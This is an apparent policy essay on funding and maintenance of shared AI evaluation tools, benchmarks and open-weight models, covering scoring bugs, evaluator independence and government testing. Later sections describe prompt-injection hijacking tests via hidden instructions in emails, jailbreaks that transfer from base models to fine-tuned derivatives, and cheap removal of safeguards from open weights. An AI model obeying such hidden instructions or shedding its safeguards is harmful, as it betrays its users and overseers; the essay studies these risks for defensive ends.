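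A funder would have to keep revising such a list. Everyone can use what automated auditing produces, but Anthropic also has a reason to pay for it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, calls it "extremely useful" for Anthropic's own work.

Even a grant that adds to total safety spending can increase the expected harm from accidents. Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a model, but would lose $5 billion in an accident that cost society as a whole $100 billion. At a 30 percent risk of an accident, the developer's expected loss is $1.5 billion, so it does not release the model. If charitable research reduces the risk to 10 percent, the developer's expected loss falls to $500 million and it releases the model, which exposes society to an expected loss of $10 billion. Guest and colleagues call this a "dangerous valley" and suggest that regulators should be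 able to block such releases.

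## Who pays for shared alignment tools and evaluations

Researchers who test or study AI models share a small set of free programs. Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness give a model questions or tasks and score the results. TransformerLens lets researchers read and change the numbers inside a model while it runs, which helps them work out how it reaches its answers. Petri is the automated auditing tool that Rinehart's claim that models are behaving better is based on. The National Deep Inference Fabric is a computing service for looking inside models that are too large for most universities to run.

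| Tool | Owner | Funding | Maintainers | Users | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | British government | Over 240 contributors; number active unclear | METR, Apollo Research, other governments | Ten releases in August |
| LM Evaluation Harness | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | Foundations and AI companies | 15 staff and about a dozen volunteers for all of EleutherAI's work | NVIDIA, Cohere, hundreds of papers | New version in May, with many scoring fixes |
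| TransformerLens | Independent project | Donations in 2025; now unclear | Two named | Over 500 public code repositories | Redesigned version in April |
| Petri | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | Anthropic at first; now unclear | Unclear | Anthropic, UK AI Security Institute | New owner since May |
| National Deep Inference Fabric | Northeastern University | $9 million from the US government | Unclear | US researchers and students | Offers free remote access |

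Apart from TransformerLens, none of these projects seems to publish its number of active maintainers. Contributor counts are no substitute, because many people send one fix and never return, as happened at OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

### From a government budget to a donation appeal

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released its testing software, Inspect, to the public in May 2024. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own software. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. The release list in UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) has ten versions in August and ten more by 26 September, which shows that somebody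 is fixing bugs in Inspect, though such frequent releases can also mean that it has many.

The institute needs Inspect for its own tests, so it has good reason to maintain the software even though everyone else uses it for free. Inspect Evals, a companion collection of over 200 ready-made tests, has less secure support. Arcadia Impact manages the collection, whose maintainers described their plans on Manifund, a site where projects ask for donations. The tests may need as much upkeep as Inspect, because each has its own data, prompts and scoring rules.

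Bryce Meyer, who maintains TransformerLens, also sought funding on Manifund. In 2025 he asked for $13,000 to pay himself and a less experienced developer for two months, or $30,000 to keep going for the rest of the year. A supporter commented on Manifund that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, METR and Apollo Research. Split among 500 repositories, the $30,000 would have come to $60 each. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens but had not worked on it for a while, had suggested that Meyer apply, and he funded the two-month request. Meyer later reported that full-time work had funding until the end of the year.

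The TransformerLens appeal worked, but the first money came from one donor, who knew the software because he had written it, and it lasted months rather than years. In February 2026 Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer because Meyer needed to step back. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) doesn't give Meyer's reasons, which may have had nothing to do with money. Meyer had worked with Larson on several earlier projects, so he had much better grounds for trusting his successor than Collin had for trusting Jia Tan at xz.

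Larson documents a shortfall in upkeep. Developers had to rewrite every new type of model to fit earlier versions of TransformerLens. Support for new models fell behind the field, requests for missing ones kept growing, and any difference between the rewritten model and the original could introduce a hidden error. Version 3.0 instead runs the original model and adds a layer that lets researchers inspect it. It supports about 9,000 models, up from the roughly 200 that Meyer reported for version 2. The old design therefore contributed to the shortfall at least as much as a lack of developer time did. Donors found the redesign easier to support than routine upkeep, perhaps because it had a clear end. It should also make upkeep cheaper.

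Anthropic paid for Petri's early development through its fellowship programme, and has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed the tool to Meridian Labs, whose founder created Inspect (Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted other companies to see Petri's results as neutral, which is sensible because rivals might not trust a test that one of them controls. But the handover also means that Meridian Labs must now find the money or staff for upkeep. A tool for testing every company's models needs repairs even if nobody adds a feature. Meridian Labs has already had to change how Petri describes tools to the models it tests, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok rejected the old format.

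The National Deep Inference Fabric is the most expensive tool in the table because it includes hardware. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) provided $9 million, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. The award record on HigherGov describes a system that hosts the largest open models so that researchers can run repeatable experiments on them. Researchers can each have their own copy of TransformerLens, but they have to share the Fabric's processor time. A grant can pay for the machines once, but the electricity, repairs and support staff cost money every year.

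### A scoring error in 3,751 models

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used to run a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. The LM Evaluation Harness did the testing. One test had 1,324 difficult school and university maths problems with known answers, and a program had to decide whether each model's answer matched. As Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) explains, that program could go wrong at each of three stages:

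1. It looked for the answer inside a fixed sentence beginning "Final answer is". If a model wrote "the sum is 7/9" instead, the program found no answer and marked it wrong.
2. It converted the answer into a standard mathematical form. It couldn't read "100%" or many sets and matrices, and it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the single number 0.
3. It compared the result with the correct answer. It treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different, and also "k = 1" and "1".

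Suppose two models each solve 600 of the 1,324 problems, and one always uses the fixed sentence while the other uses it half the time. The first scores 45 percent and the second 23 percent, although they are equally good at maths.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the scoring program and rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. Models gained an average of 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. The Qwen family's scores more than doubled. DeepSeek's almost tripled, mainly because the old program couldn't read the boxed answers that DeepSeek models gave. The top 20 in maths changed considerably. In the overall ranking, which combined several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

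The faulty scores went back to June 2024. A user called SandInTheDunes had noticed one and asked, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, why a Qwen model did so badly at maths. The leaderboard's team replied that such models didn't follow the format of the examples in the prompt. This was true, but it meant that the test partly measured whether models followed a format. Log4j's maintainers had also made an important problem seem harmless when they told Löser that the behaviour he complained about was a feature.

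Once someone had written the new scoring program, the leaderboard needed only three changed lines of code to use it. Hugging Face had money, so a lack of it is a poor explanation for the delay. Its team had thousands of models to rank and may have had little reason to examine a low score that seemed to come from the model's own errors. In *About GSM8K Scores*, another user, Weyaxi, noticed scores changing on a different maths test and learned that a bug had affected about 150 models. Hugging Face credited its community with finding that bug.

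The shared testing software also had errors. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) list the repairs made in the May 2026 version of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*. The harness had been stripping brackets from the answers to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, which could change the meaning of a formula. It dropped the body of the question in RACE, a reading test. Its median calculation could return the wrong score from a set. They don't say how many published results these errors affected, and readers can't easily tell whether a paper's results were affected unless the researchers name the version they used.

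Users made many of these repairs. The version contains 59 changes and has 26 first-time contributors, one of whom supplied 13 of the changes. Open-source development is working here as its supporters hope, but the repairs also suggest that nobody had been checking these parts of the harness systematically. Ecosyste.ms recorded 628 open issues in September 2025. As with Debian's bug reports, the count is a poor measure of how serious the issues were.

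Hugging Face has since retired the leaderboard, saying that its tests were becoming obsolete. A ranking on tests that most good models pass is of little use even if every score is correct, so this is different from closing for lack of upkeep. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) still introduces the harness as the software behind the leaderboard. Papers with Code, a site that collected results from thousands of tests, is a more worrying example. Meta owned the site and closed it in July 2025, although the company could easily have afforded to keep it running.

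### Who pays for an evaluation, and who sees it first

Software like Inspect only runs tests. Somebody also has to write the questions, choose the models and judge the results, which usually costs far more. The source of that money matters because evaluators may be reluctant to publish bad news about a company that pays them, and because anyone who sees the questions early can prepare for them.

The government funds UK AISI, so its budget depends on ministers and no developer can cut it. But the institute has relied largely on voluntary agreements to test models before release, where it learns things about them that the public doesn't know. A developer that disliked its findings could be slower to agree next time.

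METR relies on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from several donors, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's *Why donate?* says that having many independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that this independence has limits. METR accepts gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, and keeps such gifts below half of its funding. Companies also give it free access to their models for evaluations and other research.

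The limit of half is fairly loose. An evaluator with a budget of $20 million could receive nearly $10 million from people who work at the companies it tests, and many of them own shares in those companies. They may well give because they want strict tests, and dozens of separate donors have less influence than a single corporate donor. Relying on free access to models may be the bigger problem, because METR can find other donors but can't get an unreleased model from anyone except its developer.

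Developers can also commission tests directly. OpenAI paid the research nonprofit Epoch AI to produce FrontierMath, a set of original maths problems that can take an expert hours or days. OpenAI received most of the problems and their answers. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said OpenAI had promised not to train models on the problems, and it withheld some answers to check for memorisation. Even if OpenAI kept its promise, other developers had to compete on a test for which a rival had most of the answers.

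OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test that might otherwise not have existed, but its funding didn't guarantee correct answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The site systems-analysis.ru counts 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore had only a slight effect on comparisons between models, but they would have led people to underestimate how close models were to solving every problem.

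Correcting 147 problems this difficult takes a lot of skilled work, and Epoch could do it partly because it has general funding. The donor list on Epoch AI's website includes $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. It also includes a separate $70,000 grant for FrontierMath in March 2025. If Epoch had been paid only for new problems, it would have had more reason to write more of them than to check the old ones.

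Commercial ranking sites are the fourth source of funding. The best known, LMArena, began as a university project called Chatbot Arena and became a company in 2025. Visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Developers could test several versions of a model privately before choosing one to release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

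Private testing helps a developer even if all its versions are equally good. Suppose chance varies each version's score with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A developer that tests 27 versions and publishes only the best score will then gain about 20 points over their true level on average, while a smaller developer that submits one version will gain nothing. The site could remove most of this advantage by counting only votes cast after release, but it has a commercial reason to keep large developers happy because they are its most likely customers.

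### Pooled money and new research

Several funds pool money for AI safety from more than one donor, as the Core Infrastructure Initiative did for open-source software. The Audacious Project's gift to METR was part of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND. Canary was meant to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and put them into use, so it supports upkeep better than a grant that ends when a paper is published. METR's list of results from the support it has received includes a measure of how long a task AI agents can complete and a pilot report on risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

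The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million in October 2023. The companies and several charities contributed to the fund, whose main aim was to develop new evaluations and new ways of probing models for weaknesses. UK AISI opened its Alignment Project, which pays for alignment research, in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen its first 60 projects.

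Both funds may cover some maintenance in practice, because a researcher can use part of a grant to repair software the project needs. But a fund for new research can also add to the software that needs maintaining. If 60 projects each released one tool that needed five hours of work a month, the total would be 300 hours a month, or about two full-time jobs, long after the grants had ended. Many of those tools could safely be abandoned, but a funder would need to notice which few had become important, and by then the researchers who wrote them might have moved to other work.

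The largest funding pool almost entirely leaves out shared alignment tools and evaluations. Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* describes this pool, Humanity AI, as a group of ten foundations that announced $500 million over five years in October 2025. Its five areas include democracy, education and security, and none mentions evaluation methods or safety tools. Leclerc estimates that outside funding for AI safety research totaled $110 million to $130 million in 2024, about 60 percent of it from the donor now called Coefficient Giving. The estimate excludes AI companies' spending on their own research.

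A donor this dominant can pay for a shared tool by itself, like the large cloud company in the example of 400 firms. It can also make neglect less likely, because one well-informed grant officer can notice a struggling project sooner than 500 separate users can organise a collection. But if that officer is not interested in software, a project may have few other places to ask for money.

### How well the comparison with OpenSSL holds

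TransformerLens in 2025 looks much like OpenSSL before Heartbleed. Rich organisations used it, its maintainer needed a fairly small sum, and most of its users seem to have given nothing. EleutherAI has also had OpenSSL's staffing problem. When it became a formal nonprofit in 2023, The Decoder quoted its view that doing research on top of a 40-hour work week was "unsustainable for most contributors". It now has 15 full- and part-time staff, but its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired people away at three or four times their pay.

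OpenSSL's users left its developers short of money, but they generally didn't hire them away from the project. Companies that benefit from shared AI tools can also make them more expensive to maintain by competing to hire their maintainers. A $30,000 grant won't keep someone who could earn ten times as much elsewhere, unless they prefer independent work, as some do. A company may also let a maintainer it hires keep contributing, as many employers do with Linux.

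New features also attract help more easily than checking does. The May version of the harness added support for products from NVIDIA, Intel and others, which helps those companies and their customers, much like the features that OpenSSL's clients paid for. The difference is that the same version also included a long list of repairs to tests that everyone uses, many from people with no obvious commercial reason to make them.

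The number of users also matters. Most of the world's websites depended on OpenSSL, but few of their owners had heard of it. The people who use TransformerLens or Inspect are mostly researchers who choose the tool themselves, work with it every day, can read its code and notice when it breaks. Nanda could identify a maintainer who needed money and pay him within the same small community, which would have been much harder among OpenSSL's millions of users. Ignorance is therefore less likely to explain underfunding here, and users who know about a shortfall but give nothing are more clearly free riding.

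Academic credit is often said to favour new research over upkeep, which is plausible because a new test can become a well-known paper and a corrected bracket can't. Callum McDougall, who supported Meyer's appeal, called running such libraries smoothly "a neglected and difficult task". But that is one person's opinion, given in support of a grant, and none of the records of these five tools measures how much credit or career advantage maintainers lose. EleutherAI partly remedies the problem by publishing each version of the harness as a citable work with a list of authors. The newcomer who supplied 13 changes is one of the 30 people listed for May.

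Neglecting shared evaluations also has different consequences from neglecting open-source software. Heartbleed could expose passwords within seconds, and nobody could make them secret again. A wrong test score can often be corrected, as Hugging Face showed, if somebody has kept the models' answers or can rerun the test. Decisions that relied on the score, such as releasing a model that had seemed safe, are harder to undo.

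There seems to be no documented case of poor upkeep of a shared tool hiding dangerous behaviour in a released model. The known errors mostly made models look less capable than they were, or stopped researchers from studying the newest ones. But errors in safety tests could easily make models look safer than they are. Petri, for example, could lose the record of a conversation when the judge model refused to score it, until Meridian Labs fixed the bug. If judge models refuse most often when a conversation is disturbing, the lost records would have been the ones researchers most needed to see.

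## Who tests and repairs open-weight models

When a testing program strips the brackets from an answer, any programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. An open-weight model is much harder to repair. It is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer set by training the model on a huge amount of data. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has a base model with 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Anyone can download and adapt the file, but users usually can't predict what the model will do by reading the numbers, so they find most flaws by trying it out.

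Users can't easily rebuild an open-weight model. A programmer can correct a line of OpenSSL and produce a working library on an ordinary computer. Rebuilding a large model takes the original training data, which most developers keep private, and far more computing power than most users can afford.

A company that hosts a closed model can correct it for all its customers at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't recall every copy or make users adopt an update. Log4j's users also had to install fixes themselves, but a retrained model may answer many unrelated questions differently, so companies that use the model have to retest their products before switching to the new version.

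Outsiders can still repair some flaws without the original data. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 refused to answer some political questions, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or answered them with the Communist Party's line. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two repairs. In one, developers trained the model further on factual answers to those questions. In the other, they removed the parameters most closely linked to the censorship. Both left most of the model's other abilities intact. But people can also remove useful safeguards quickly and cheaply, as UK AISI warns, so a developer can't be sure its repairs will stay in place.

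### How flaws pass from one model to another

Many developers fine-tune somebody else's model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. Others merge several models or compress one to run on cheaper computers. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found family trees with many generations. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) reports about 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models in the same collection.

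Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. Only 136 of them had served as the base for other models, but these had 419 derivatives. The database had flagged 43 of the derivatives, about 10 percent. Some of the 43 may have had flaws of their own, and some unflagged derivatives may have inherited flaws that no scanner had looked for. Four base models accounted for 206 of the 419 derivatives, so checking those four would have covered the bases of almost half the derivatives.

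One of the four models, which judges whether text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads and 24 derivatives. It was saved in an old format that can run code when a program opens the file. Only four of the derivatives had switched to a safer format that stores just the model's numbers, and most of the 24 had never been scanned. This kind of flaw is fairly easy to fix because changing the format doesn't alter what the model has learned.

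Flaws in what a model has learned can also pass to its derivatives. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. *One Leak Away* (2025) shows that attackers can develop jailbreaks on a public base model and then use them against private models fine-tuned from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek's models may also inherit censorship without their users knowing.

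Each fine-tuned model needs its own test, because fine-tuning can create problems that the base model didn't have. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 versions of two base models. Even versions trained on the same data with the same settings could get different scores for harmful answers, depending on the random numbers used in training. An unchanged copy of a software library doesn't need a separate test in this way, because it behaves like the original.

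### What developers do after release

Developers have a strong reason to test an open-weight model before releasing it, since they can't recall the weights afterward. Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

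A developer can fix a released model's flaws in the next version instead of correcting the old one. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model. Users who switch may get a safer model, but those who have built a product around GLM-5.2 must either accept its known flaws or do the work of switching. Flaws in the shared base model may also remain in GLM-5.3 unless later training removed them.

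Users who run a model on their own computers often pay the developer nothing, so the developer gets little direct reward for repairing an old version for them. It may still want to protect its reputation, and the same repairs may help customers who pay it to host the model.

### What American companies do with Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that companies told the committees the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt.

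Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the models' developers.

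This is good evidence that large companies rely heavily on free models, but three companies are too few to show how common the practice is. Nobody has a reliable total. A model can pass from product to product under a new name, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, and spending figures leave out free downloads.

The committees are mainly concerned with national security, not upkeep. They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American networks before Congress paid to remove it. They also warn that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. These licences could make dependence on the models expensive, but they could also help pay for repairs. A model that large companies must pay to use is closer to a club good. Its developer would then earn money from companies that run the model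 themselves, but it could spend all of that money on its next model.

Companies have good reason to test a model in their own products. Airbnb, for example, would soon hear from guests if its assistant gave them the wrong cancellation rules. It has less reason to look for flaws that would affect only other companies, or to publish its repairs. Some companies already keep their security patches for open-source code to themselves, and they could do the same with repairs to models.

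Smaller users may not know enough to test a model properly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes organisations that must decide whether to use, block or patch a fine-tuned model without full information about how its supplier trained it. The paper proposes a safety patch that needs no retraining, which could spare users from waiting for the supplier. But somebody still has to notice the problem and apply the patch. Nguyen and colleagues looked for common patterns in 817 public software projects that used flagged models, and none of those patterns showed developers checking where the models came from or making them safe. Some developers had switched on a setting that lets a model's files run code.

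### What Hugging Face can check for everyone

Hugging Face can warn far more users than any other company can. It shows the results of scans by outside security companies. By April 2025 one of them, Protect AI, had run 4 million scans covering 1.4 million repositories. These scans look for dangerous code and hidden changes to a model's structure, but they aren't designed to test whether a model will help with a crime or censor an answer.

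A warning on the original model also doesn't reach people who download a derivative. Hugging Face already records many of the links between models, so it could show the parent's warning on each derivative's page. This would probably take much less work than having every user trace a model's ancestry. But developers don't always declare the parent, and Hugging Face would need to remove the warning from any derivative that has switched to a safe format.

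### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, and UK AISI have both tested leading open-weight models:

| Model | Tester and date | What it tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, April 2026 | Capabilities | About eight months behind leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking | Mixed results on safety |
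| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, 2026 | Hacking skills | Similar to closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skills | Preliminary assessment |

The most useful of these for companies that build on open models is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own servers. In one test the model worked as an assistant with access to emails, calendars and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. A program that kept inventing new attacks needed more attempts to hijack it than to hijack other open models, but fewer than it needed for closed American ones.

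The safeguards were less reliable. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. Part of that difference may come from the test conditions, because the American models ran with extra filters and GLM-5.2 ran without them. The comparison is fair for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no filters, but a company can add its own.

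CAISI gave users results on hacking skills, hijacking and safeguards, where Z.ai had published none. Its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro also served as a check on DeepSeek's claims. The model did worse in CAISI's private tests than the company's technical report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

UK AISI and CAISI can find flaws in an open-weight model, but they can't install fixes on other people's computers. Their tests are more likely to lead to changes in the model if they take place before the weights are public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI made available on 16 July and planned to release for download by 27 July. That left at most 11 days to test the model and act on the results.

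The governments' priorities also affect what they test. UK AISI measures the gap between open and closed models partly to tell defenders how long they have before dangerous hacking skills become available without safeguards. This is useful to everyone, but a company can't use it to judge whether a model is safe to build on. Most of the tests cover the newest and most powerful models. A small model that sorts text by mood may be used in hundreds of software projects but never be important enough for a government to test.

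American politics adds another bias, which could mean that flaws in American open-weight models get less attention. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST published a statement in which the commerce secretary said the results showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI's favourable finding on GLM-5.2 and hijacking suggests that its tests are not just advocacy. But the House chairs want systematic tests of Chinese models, and *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a bill that would publicise the risks of Chinese models while promoting American ones.

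### What Ai2 publishes and who pays for it

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models with their training data, instructions for repeating the training, and copies of the models saved at different stages. Researchers can use these to find the cause of a flaw as well as its effects.

The company Goodfire investigated how training had changed the open-weight model Olmo 3. Ai2 explains that one stage of training used pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. This stage made the model more capable, but also more likely to give dangerous instructions if the request was presented as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the answer marked as better helped with a harmful request and the other didn't. It then tested changes meant to fix the problem while keeping the model's new abilities. It also found that the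 model had become more likely to write stories in which characters' flatulence kills fish, a change that testers would be unlikely to look for.

Outsiders couldn't trace a problem to its source this way in most commercial open-weight models because they don't have the data. Goodfire did the work to demonstrate a new method, and such demonstrations won't necessarily cover the flaws that matter most to users.

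Ai2's funders pay mainly for research and new models. GeekWire reports that Ai2 gets major funding from a body linked to the family of its founder, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. The US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia also back a five-year, $152 million project (about $30 million a year) to build open models for science. Ai2 can use some of this money to improve a released model, and it updated Olmo 3 to version 3.1 about three weeks after release, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. But none of these funders seems to have set aside money specifically for repairing old models.

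Commercial developers similarly prefer new models, and some of their money is public too. The House committees say state investment funds and subsidised computing power help leading Chinese developers offer cheap models while making heavy losses. This support helps them win users, who may then depend on a version nobody has promised to repair.

Charitable funding also has limits. When Ai2's chief executive left in March 2026, its board chair, Bill Hilf, said the cost of research on the largest open models was "extraordinary" and the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent on keeping up. Ai2's existing projects still had funding. But if Ai2 focuses on smaller models, the models outsiders can examine most fully will be increasingly unlike those companies use most.

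### How long old models stay in use

Companies replace AI models much faster than software libraries. If a repair takes two months and users switch to a new model after six, the repair helps them for only four months, while a similar repair to OpenSSL could help people for decades. A developer with a fixed budget may do more good by making the next model safer. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) argues that models' useful lives are getting shorter in research too.

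But by its main measure, a model's lifespan ends when use falls below half its peak. A model that peaked at 100,000 users could still have 49,000 after its lifespan ended, and some of them might be running it in products they seldom update. There seem to be no figures on how many copies of old models are still running, and download counts can't show this, just as they couldn't for Log4j.

Old models can remain useful. Pythia, a family of small models released in 2023, became one of the most widely used of its kind in research (Wiggers 2026, *Introducing Olmicro*). This is weak evidence that old models need repairs, because researchers often want a model to stay exactly the same so that they can compare results. Outside research, Nextcloud, whose software Germany's federal government uses, had chosen Olmo 3 by November 2026, about a year after its release (Ai2, *How Olmo 3 earned the highest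 ethical rating from Nextcloud*). DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months, so in the meantime it would have to tolerate any flaw or repair the model itself.

A model's components can also outlast any one version, as GLM-5.2's base model did. Developers can reuse training data and tests too. If Ai2 removes a harmful example from data it will use again, every later model trained on that data benefits, even if nobody repairs Olmo 3.
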